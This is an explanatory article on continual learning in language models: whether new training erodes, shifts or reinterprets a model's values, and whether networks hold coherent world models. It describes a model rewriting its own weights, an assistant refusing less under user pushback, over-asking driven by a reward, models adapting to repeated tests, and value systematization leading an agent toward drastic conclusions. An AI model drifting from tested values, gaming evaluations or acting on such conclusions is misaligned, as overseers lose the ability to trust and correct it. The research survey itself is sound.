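# Whether neural networks can learn new information without losing or changing their values

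## What the question means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Everything it has learned, from French grammar to a habit of refusing to help with fraud, is stored in one set of numbers called its weights, and further training changes those numbers. A developer who wants the model to know a hospital's new procedures must either change the same numbers that store the model's principles or keep the procedures outside them. Researchers disagree about how much new information a model can absorb before its values change, and about whether it has anything coherent enough to call a picture of the world.

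### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network an example, scores how wrong the output was (the score is called the loss), and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then takes a small step downhill:

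new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

The program repeats this step an enormous number of times. Each step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and the rule does not mark some weights as holding facts and others as holding values.

In pretraining, the examples are books, websites and other general text, and the task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of how language models can go on learning, give the standard loss for a text of T tokens:

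L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum. If the probability was one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add a lot. After this stage, the model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation.

Post-training gives the model its manner, refusals and values. Developers usually begin with pairs of instructions and good responses, and train the model to give those responses a high probability. They then train it on human preferences. In one common method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The usual algorithm for this, PPO, compares the new probability of an answer with the old one and gives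 no extra credit once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. This discourages large changes in any single update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

Post-training can change a model a great deal. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi infers that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The inference is based on one graph, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

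Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A company might fine-tune a model on its own legal documents. A variant called LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Information can also reach a model without any training. The context window is the text available to the model while it produces an answer, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, puts the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro at roughly 2 million tokens, or about 25 novels. A fact in the window can affect every sentence of the reply, but it doesn't change the weights, and a new conversation starts without it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) describes this as a basic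 limitation of existing models, which cannot move what they pick up in context into their long-term weights.

Continual learning, which means learning from a stream of new data or experience while keeping what was learned before, would remedy that lack. Chen and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the total loss over a sequence of tasks. But the tasks arrive one after another, and by the fifth the developer may no longer have the data for the first. The more important problem here is that the total loss reflects a model's honesty only if somebody has included examples that test for it.

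### World models and coherence

A network might answer questions about a city because it has something like a map inside or because it has stored many answers, and its answers can look the same either way. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. The paper's definition of a world model therefore concerns what happens inside the network.

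Their main example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image (call this step α). The first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into internal activity, and the second part, f₂, turns that activity into commands for the motors. Now let M be the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains M as a world model if some simple function g can read M off the internal activity and get the right answer, where the right answer is what a simple mapping φ₁ from the room itself to the floor plan would give:

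φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The path from the room through the camera, the network and the readout must end at the same point on the plan as the direct path from the room.

The function g must be simple because a complicated enough g could calculate the position even if the network had not computed it. Researchers therefore often require g to be linear. Li and colleagues add more conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. This is stricter than it sounds, because counts of which words occur together already contain rough geographic information. They call the model "emergent" if no simple function can read M from the output either, as one could if the task were to report the robot's position.

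A representation could meet all of these conditions and still have no effect on what the network does. To be a causal world model, M also has to predict some aspect of the network's behavior. In the classic case, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked the reviewer's mood. When they held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text.

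Li and colleagues speculate that people will find at most local world models in a general-purpose system, each of which works only in some range of situations. They think many networks mix a world model with assorted rules of thumb. Their definition also covers only the state of the world at a given moment. A model that has to take in new information also needs to represent how things change, which the term "world model" commonly includes.

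A world model can also be coherent, meaning that its parts agree and it treats the same situation the same way however that situation is reached or described. Li and colleagues do not define coherence, but their equation suggests what it would require. "The chemist is left of the bank" and "the bank is right of the chemist" describe the same street, so both sentences should put the network into the same state of M, and every answer that depends on M should then agree. A coherent model can still be wrong, just as a floor plan with the sofa in the wrong corner gives consistent but wrong directions. A network made of many local models could also contain contradictions that appear only when a question involves two of those models at once.

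A coherent model would integrate a new fact, which means it would also update the beliefs that depend on that fact. "Belief" here means only what the model treats as true across its answers. If a town moves its market from Saturday to Sunday, a model that has merely memorised the change can state the new day, but one that has integrated it will also tell a visitor who leaves on Saturday night that she will miss the market, and will stop recommending the Saturday bus for it.

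### Values, and what a test can show

The workable definition of a language model's values is behavioural: they are the stable tendencies in what it favours, refuses and recommends, measured across many situations. A single refusal proves little, but a model that refuses the same request in a thousand wordings, whether the person is polite or tells a sad story, has a value in this sense. Value drift is an unintended change in these tendencies, caused by training or use that had another aim.

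This leaves open what the model "really" wants, if that phrase has a definite meaning for a neural network. A cashier who has given correct change for ten years may be honest or afraid of the camera, and the till records fit both explanations. A model's good behaviour can also have more than one explanation. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, notes that a test measures behaviour in the situations the evaluators chose, and that good results there do not establish that a system will respect its limits elsewhere.

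The gap between a model's measured tendencies and its values makes it harder to show that the values survived training than to show that something changed. If the measured tendencies shift, something has changed, even if we don't know what underlies them. But when they stay the same, the values may have survived or may have changed in ways nobody tested.

A model's values can fail in three ways when it learns. First, the model can lose them. For example, a pharmacy's chat assistant might always ask what other medicines a customer takes before it suggests a painkiller. If the pharmacy fine-tunes the assistant on thousands of brisk sales conversations to teach it the new stock, it could learn the stock but stop asking about other medicines.

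Values can also shift, so that a model keeps a tendency but acts on it in different situations. This happened to Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of its reward came from the edits it made to users' code. There was no penalty for asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, so training pushed the model towards asking. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward ever reversed the push, and the rate of edits would have collapsed if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Users could easily have mistaken the extra questions for conscientiousness.

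In the remaining failure, the model still states the same values, but new beliefs change how it acts on them. For example, an assistant for parents that puts the baby's health first might be trained on documents that falsely state that honey is safe for newborns. It would still say that the baby's health comes first, but when asked about a newborn's cough, it would suggest honey, which can carry the spores that cause infant botulism.

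Each failure calls for a different check. Repeating the old tests will usually expose a loss. A shift may show only as a slow trend across results that each look acceptable. Questions about principles will miss the honey case, because the model's answers to them have not changed. That case is also awkward because new beliefs *ought* to change recommendations. If the documents had been true, the new advice would have been integration working as intended, and a model whose advice never changed would have learned nothing useful.

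### How released models take in new information

As of late November 2026, developers mostly avoid these problems by not changing a model's weights between releases. The most familiar workaround is search, in which the system fetches web pages or documents and places them in the context window. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

Memory features work in much the same way. According to Transformer, Claude appears to remember a user because it can consult a separate database of notes from earlier chats. IT之家's *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本，主动记忆与专注能力下放* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how Meta's newer version, Active Memory, carries details from one conversation to another. The app's memory module controls storage and deletion. Meta says that in its own tests, which no outside party has checked, its Muse assistant now uses the key context correctly in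 90% of tasks, up from 76%.

The weights themselves change when a new version comes out, and versions now come quickly. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to the second week of November. According to Exame, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and added a conversational version of Sol to ChatGPT six days later. Values can change with each new version, but the version's weights are fixed, so the developer can test it before releasing it to the public.

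Business customers can also change models themselves. Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*, reports that Microsoft's Foundry platform now lets organisations apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data. Google's Vertex AI offers LoRA fine-tuning for Gemini models. In such cases, the people who alter the model did not give it its values.

Cursor has gone furthest towards a released model that learns while in use. As Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, the company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current Composer, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs its test suites on the result. It releases the new weights if nothing has become significantly worse. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often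 and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The weights do not change during a conversation, but a user may get a slightly different model in the afternoon than in the morning. No other company's released language model appears to have worked this way by late November 2026.

Caution is part of the reason models don't usually keep learning after release. According to Transformer, if every piece of user feedback updated the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and enough well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training. At Davos in early 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a related worry that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests done beforehand may no longer apply.

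Behrouz and colleagues go beyond existing products by proposing an offline "sleep" phase, in which a model transfers recent information from short-term memory into lasting weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that this consolidation changes what a model believes without looking anything up, whereas retrieval changes what it can look up. Google tested the method on open models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights and has not announced a product that uses it.

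In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, some graded answers to maths problems and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a gain of only 1.1 percentage points under the researchers' first protocol, which had no outside check before the model submitted its edit. Under the second, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five in eight reported sessions, and the best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The evidence covers one model family and only mathematics, and nobody had independently replicated it by 26 November. The researchers themselves ask for a person to approve every model made this way.

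### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is how readily a network changes in response to new data, and stability is how well it keeps what it already has. The two conflict within a single set of weights. A network that changes easily learns new material but risks catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities, while one that resists change keeps its abilities but learns little. Chen and colleagues distinguish collision, where an update overwrites something older knowledge still needs; isolation, where new material gets separate weights; and fusion, where old and new combine. Isolation protects existing knowledge but can stop new knowledge from helping it. Fusion allows that help but is harder to control. The conflict is sharper for values because integrating a new fact requires updating every belief and recommendation it bears on, and a developer who wants stable values has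 good reason to fear such widespread changes.

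## Four answers and the case for each

Researchers give four main answers to this question. Some think careful training can preserve both knowledge and values. Others expect values to change because the weights that encode them also encode everything else the model learns. Some doubt that current networks have any coherent picture of the world that a new fact could fit into. Others argue that a model could keep every value its developer gave it and still come to act on those values in ways the developer would reject. Many researchers accept more than one of these views.

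### Careful updating preserves both

The optimistic view is that forgetting and value drift come from crude training methods. The argument is:

1. Training on new data damages earlier behaviour when it moves the model further than the new task requires.
2. Developers can limit that movement by taking small steps, by training the model on answers it has produced itself, and by mixing in examples from earlier training, which is called rehearsal.
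3. A model's values are among the things it learned earlier, so methods that limit forgetting also protect its values.
4. If some drift remains, developers can correct it by continuing to train the values.
5. So a model can keep learning without losing its knowledge or its values.

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers usually use KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible output y:

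KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) log [p_old(y) / p_new(y)]

The result is zero if the two versions agree exactly. If the old model answered "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the new one gives each answer half the time, the result is about 0.37. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes forgetting to this quantity, measured on the new task, rather than to the choice of training algorithm.

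Many changes to the weights can teach a model the same task, and some disturb its old behaviour much more than others. According to *RL's Razor*, on-policy training, which uses answers the model has produced itself, tends to find the changes that disturb the old behaviour least. This makes sense because it makes some of the answers the model already gives more likely, while answers written by someone else can pull the model towards wording and reasoning it would almost never produce.

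Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, but it needs a way to score answers, and many tasks come only with examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues avoid this problem in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) by using the model as its own teacher. One copy of the model has an expert's example in its context window and the other doesn't. The copy without the example attempts the task, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the copy with the example.

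A small change on the new task doesn't guarantee a small change elsewhere, though. A model could learn to draft contracts and hardly change on legal prompts, but change a lot in how it talks to a distressed teenager. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore measures the divergence on text from the old task, and proves that this divergence limits how much reward the model can lose on that task. A developer needs the old data to use this guarantee, which is a good argument for rehearsal. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) also raises some doubt about how much on-policy training contributes, giving most of the credit to a low learning rate, the step size in the training rule.

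All this applies to values only if they behave like other things a model has learned. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) claims that they do. It treats the loss of safe behaviour as catastrophic forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning to prevent it. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame "poor optimization choices, rather than inherent trade-offs" for many of the safety problems that follow fine-tuning. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, likewise call the supposed trade-off between safety and usefulness "not fundamental". Their method estimates during training how unsafe the model is becoming and restricts the updates accordingly. The estimate comes either from a judge or from the network's internal activity before it begins to answer.

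I would put less weight on this step than on the others.

Kim and colleagues define safety as refusing harmful requests, and *Unforgotten Safety* measures it by how often attacks succeed. A model could do well on both measures after becoming more flattering or less frank.

Supporters can also point to the size of current models. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025, Stephanie Chan (2026) says that catastrophic forgetting is less of an issue now, partly because large models have more capacity and new material interferes less with old. Liu's *Is Continual Learning Easy with a Foundation Model?* says that strong foundation models (large models with broad pretraining) can reach the theoretical upper bounds for continual learning. But *RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody has explained why larger shifts on a new task disrupt old knowledge, or shown that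 the relationship holds in the largest models.

The proposal to keep training a model's values comes from *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues. In the third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, they imagine a model that learns from its work and gets a small amount of character training (training in the traits and principles its developer wants) every day before it goes back into use. They base the scenario on Cursor's frequent updates to Composer. Chan thinks developers cannot afford to repeat the reinforcement learning that aligns a model, so the proposal depends on a small amount of daily training being enough.

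### Knowledge and values share the same weights

A more pessimistic argument starts from how networks store what they learn:

1. A network stores its knowledge and its values in the same weights, with no barrier between them.
2. Training on new facts or tasks changes those weights, so it can change the values even if the new data contains nothing harmful.
3. A model that keeps learning after release will get much of its training from the work people give it.
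4. Nobody chooses that work for its effect on the model's values, and some of it rewards bad behaviour.
5. So the longer such a model learns on the job, the further its values can move from the ones its developer tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the first point as a missing "firewall" between safety weights and capability weights. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that people who push back usually have a legitimate reason, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though nobody has attacked it.

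In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a network's billions of weights can protect its safety behavior at the start of training on an unrelated subject, but that this protection soon fails. To see why it can hold at first, suppose that refusals depend on a thousand of the billion directions in which the weights can move. If an update pointed in a random direction, only about a millionth of its squared length would lie along those thousand, so it would rarely have much effect on refusals.

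Their explanation is that the loss forms a curved surface over the weights, so the downhill direction changes as the weights move. Under certain conditions, the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards the sensitive directions. After training time t, the model has moved along those directions by at least an amount proportional to γt², where γ is the strength of this bending. The damage to alignment grows with the square of that movement, multiplied by λ, which measures how sharply alignment responds to it:

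damage ≥ constant × λ × (γt²)² = constant × λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by sixteen. A model could therefore look stable for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

Springer and colleagues call this fragility "an intrinsic geometric property" and say that better data cannot fix it. Their proof, however, covers only early training and assumes that the new task bends the path towards the sensitive directions. The main version also assumes that the model starts out exactly as its developer wants it, although the researchers say that weaker conditions are enough. Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary fine-tuning meets the conditions.

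The argument about data doesn't depend on this geometry. During post-training, a company can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add ones that teach good behaviour. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that data from deployment "isn't selected with alignment in mind". Learning on the job then amounts to another round of post-training, one that rewards doing well at whatever job the model has. Subramani and colleagues compare this to how jobs change people. Someone whose employer rewards billable hours can become less honest about how long they worked, and someone who works in sales may get better at manipulating customers. They don't think every job would corrupt a model, and they expect the damage to depend on how much developers let the updates change it.

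If models learned after release, developers would also lose the advantage of having their safety training come last. At present, they can change whatever a model picked up in pretraining before the public uses it. Samuel Knoche warns in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that much technical alignment research assumes frozen weights. Removing dangerous information from the pretraining data would also achieve less if a model could later learn it from users.

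Testing would become harder too. Chan asks her audience to imagine that half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives. Current tests are too expensive to run on every assistant after every update. If developers ran the same tests continually anyway, the models might adapt to them, and good results would no longer be evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

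### Present networks have no coherent model to update

Both of those arguments take for granted that a model has something worth preserving or integrating. A more basic objection is that present networks lack the kind of world model that new information could join:

1. To integrate a fact, a model needs a shared representation that all the related answers depend on.
2. Present language models mostly have large numbers of separate rules of thumb, some of which contradict each other.
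3. Training on a new fact changes some of these rules and leaves others as they were.
4. So present networks can acquire new information without making it part of a coherent picture of the world.

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* calls these collections "bags of heuristics". A big enough collection can work very well. The article's main example is a language model that gave nearly perfect directions in Manhattan without learning a coherent street map.

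This would matter for learning. If a city closes a bridge, someone with a map can cross it out and work out every affected route from that one change. Someone who has memorised a million routes has to find and correct each one that used the bridge. If they were taught only a few of the new routes, they would still confidently direct people over the closed bridge on the others.

The idea that a mind needs an internal model of the world is much older than language models. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality could try out alternatives before acting. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected this approach, arguing that "the world is its own best model". A system that can observe the world directly has less need of an accurate internal model. This argument works better for a robot in a room than for a language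 model answering questions about things it cannot observe.

Quanta Magazine reports that several prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, believed that large language models must contain a small-scale model of reality. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that one will form if they train networks on enough video, simulations and other material besides text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks it will take an entirely new architecture. His objection applies only to the present kind of network and leaves open the possibility that a future one could have a coherent world model. Li and colleagues take an intermediate position, suggesting that general-purpose systems contain local world models mixed with rules of thumb.

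The article is about knowledge, but its argument extends to values. If a model's honesty is also a collection of separate habits, training could weaken it in sales conversations but not in medical ones. A developer testing whether honesty had survived would then get different results depending on which habits the test covered.

### A better world model can change what the values recommend

Suppose that a network does have a coherent world model, and that training never erases anything. There would still be a problem:

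1. An agent applies its values through its ontology, the set of things and categories in terms of which it describes the world.
2. Learning can change those categories, and reflection can lead the agent to reorganise its values around a simpler principle.
3. A capable agent will have reasons to reflect on its values, and one that learns continually will keep its conclusions.
4. So an agent can remember everything it was taught to value and still come to act in ways its developers would reject.

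Subramani and colleagues make this argument in the same post as the one about deployment data. They use Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions, notices that many of them concern welfare, and ends up caring mainly about maximising it. This kind of reasoning can lead people to care about animals, but it could also lead an agent to conclude that it should kill everyone to end suffering.

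One reason a language model would reflect on its values is that they conflict. A model that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet requests where it can't be all three, and may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the others. Developers also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reach values that Claude endorses after careful thought. A highly capable agent will also sometimes have to act where human preferences are unclear, so it will need to work out which goals people would endorse.

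A change in ontology could have a similar effect, for example if a model that values conscious welfare came to believe that consciousness doesn't exist. The model might carry on as before, attach its concern to something else, or conclude that nothing matters.

A model that learns continually could store such conclusions in its weights or in a memory bank. If many copies shared that memory bank, one copy's conclusions could spread to the rest.

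The weakest part of the argument is the step from reflecting on plans to reflecting on fundamental values. An agent can ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing without asking why it should follow instructions. Subramani and colleagues admit that it is less obvious that an agent would question its fundamental values, and that several other researchers disagree with them about what triggers systematization. They also think some of these changes would be improvements, so a developer who prevented all of them would also prevent moral progress.

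### Which answers fit together

The hope for careful updating and the worry about shared weights overlap considerably. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) accepts that safety and new tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions, but still proposes a remedy that estimates the safety direction at each training step from a single example. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the damage to an aligned behaviour equals the KL divergence measured on situations that call for that behaviour. This closely matches the case for rehearsal in *RL Forgets!*, which also measures change on the old data. The real contradiction is that Kim and colleagues think better optimisation choices can often prevent the damage, whereas Springer and colleagues think it follows from the geometry of training, though they also hope that methods which take curvature into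 account will help.

Chan worries about models that keep learning, but she suggests that continual learning could avoid the problem if researchers solve it "in the right ways". She borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's image of a web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while those at the centre, such as logic and fundamental values, are harder to change. She asks whether researchers could give networks a similar structure. In a later talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, she considers whether a model that can tell from its context which task it is doing could make more targeted changes to its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring separate components for safety behaviour and for new learning.

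None of these remedies deals with the choice of data. If a model is trained for a job that rewards overcharging clients, even the smallest update that makes it good at the job pushes it towards dishonesty. Careful methods can stop this from affecting unrelated behaviour, but someone still has to choose the data well or counteract it with further training in the right values.

The claim that networks lack a coherent world model is compatible with the claim that careful updating can work, because a training method could preserve a patchwork of rules as well as it could a coherent model. It fits less well with the worry that a change in a network's ontology will change its values. A network with no unified set of categories can't revise them all at once, though it could still acquire a bad new rule. But the claim about incoherence and the worry about ontology may apply to different systems.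 Someone could consistently believe that today's models are patchworks, that careful training would preserve their behaviour, and that a more coherent successor would reinterpret its values.

### The factual points in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to eight questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Do large networks hold a coherent world model, or only a collection of local rules?
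2. When a network learns a new fact through training, can it reason with that fact and adjust related beliefs?
3. Why does training on new data erase old abilities, and how much do small steps, on-policy training and rehearsal limit the loss?
4. Does ordinary training on facts and tasks move a model's values, and can better training choices prevent it?
5. Can training on a narrow subject change a model's whole character?
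6. Do new beliefs change what a model's values recommend, even if the values themselves survive?
7. Can developers avoid the problem by keeping new information outside the weights? HunterJay, in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.
8. Do more general systems find it easier or harder to learn without changing their values?

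## Whether large networks hold a coherent world model

Researchers look for world models in two ways. Some read a state of the world from the network's internal activity, then alter that activity and see whether the output changes to match. Others look only at behaviour, and check whether the network treats the same situation the same way however it arises. The results often conflict, and the same network can do very well on the first test and badly on the second.

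### Reading a state from the activations

Researchers mainly look inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact about the world from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes an input). To test whether the network uses that information, they change the activations so that the probe predicts a different state, then let the network continue and see whether its output changes to match.

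The classic example is Othello-GPT, which a team including Viégas and Wattenberg described in 2022. The team trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares, until it could predict legal next moves. They never showed it a board or the rules. They could then use probes to read the positions of the discs from the network's activations. When they edited the activations to change a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board.

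Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to one coherent board. According to Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, two later teams also argued that the network uses the board that probes find, but a 2024 analysis concluded that the network's model of the game was fragmented.

Othello-GPT handled only one game. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) looked for a simple model of space in the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, a general language model. The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly.

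If the model represents space coherently, the direction for "above and to the left" should be roughly the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues found this pattern after they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that best captured spatial relations. The sums missed the true diagonal directions by an average of 6 degrees in this reduced space and 67 degrees in the full activations. A gap is unsurprising because the full activations also carry everything else about the sentence, but the additive pattern describes only a small part of what the network is doing.

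The researchers then added the direction for one relation to the activations just before the model answered, and asked it where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 cases. It matched every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". The researchers suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't obviously explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse.

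This steering test is also fairly easy to pass, because an added direction could succeed just by making the word "above" more likely, without changing the cup's position in any model of the scene. A more convincing test would change the cup's position in the model and then ask whether a leak from it would land on the table. The experiment also covers only fixed positions, so it doesn't show whether the model can represent what happens when somebody moves the cup.

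### Two routes to the same crossing

Behavioural tests can check whether a model has a coherent map without anyone having to find the right activations. For example, a visitor walking from a station to a museum can go north and then east, or east and then north. Both routes bring her to the crossing by the church, where streets lead north and east. A model with a coherent map must allow her to take either street, whichever way she came. If it allows both streets after the first route but only the north one after the second, it is treating the crossing as two different places.

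Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this idea to measure what they call compression. They take pairs of routes that reach the same crossing on the way to the same destination, and compare the continuations the model accepts after each. The real map allows the same continuations after both routes, so any difference is an error. The compression score is in effect the share of pairs the model treats alike.

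A model could get a perfect compression score by treating every crossing alike, so the researchers also measure distinction. Suppose streets lead north and east from both the church and the mill, but the street north from the mill soon comes to a dead end. The same next turns are possible from both crossings, but "north, then north again" is possible only from the church, so that sequence distinguishes them.

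Distinction recall is the share of these telltale sequences that the model correctly accepts from one place and rejects from the other. Distinction precision measures what share of the differences the model draws between two places exist on the real map.

An older and simpler test checks only whether the model's next prediction is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that this test can be misleading, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it stores no information about the board.

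Their main experiment produced the Manhattan directions mentioned earlier. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and represented the streets as a graph with 4,580 intersections. They then generated three kinds of directions: shortest routes, shortest routes after randomly varying each street's length to imitate traffic, and random walks. They trained networks with up to 1.5 billion weights to predict the next turn.

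By ordinary standards, the networks did extremely well. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible, for trips it had not seen in training. But the new measures gave very different results:

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
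| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Some of the low scores may reflect training on efficient routes more than a poor model of the map. The test treats a turn as forbidden if the network gives it a probability below 1%, and a network trained on efficient routes should give very low probabilities to legal turns that waste time. But this can't explain the result for the network trained on random routes, which treated the same place inconsistently half the time, even though it could tell different places apart almost perfectly and a probe could nearly always find its current location.

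The researchers also drew the map that this network's directions implied. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a map, they added errors to accurate directions at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

An incoherent map matters most when something unexpected happens. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if the driver had met a detour. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the network trained on shortest routes went from producing valid routes 99% of the time to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of trips would include a detour, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The network trained on random routes still produced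 valid routes 97% of the time when each turn had a 50% chance of replacement.

The Othello networks showed the same pattern. A network trained on championship games did badly on both measures and soon failed when the researchers forced unusual moves. Another, trained on synthetic games, did well on both measures and played almost perfectly after the forced moves. Expert games and efficient routes cover a narrow range of situations, so a network can predict them without learning much about the rest of the board or the city.

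Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on seating puzzles with three people and three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement. But its compression score was only 21%, which means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, at 53%.

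### What a network trained on orbits learns about gravity

A world model should also help with tasks that nobody trained the network to do. Someone who knows a city's streets can use that knowledge to choose a site for a fire station. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how a network learns something new from a few examples. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize beyond its data in some ways rather than others. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalize in ways that fit Newton's laws.

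They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, which it saw only as lists of positions. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which follows Newton's law:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network received 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples and predicted the rest poorly.

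The researchers then fine-tuned the network on a much larger set of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. To check that the task was feasible, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples. However, this method had an easier task than the network, which had to infer the masses from the orbits.

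When researchers fine-tuned some Othello networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. This suggests that the networks had kept enough of the position for the task they were trained on and had lost much of the rest. Networks with a stronger inductive bias towards the true board were also better at learning new tasks about it, such as judging which player had more discs. Coherence therefore matters for continual learning, because a network with a poor model of the board has less to build on when it learns a new task.

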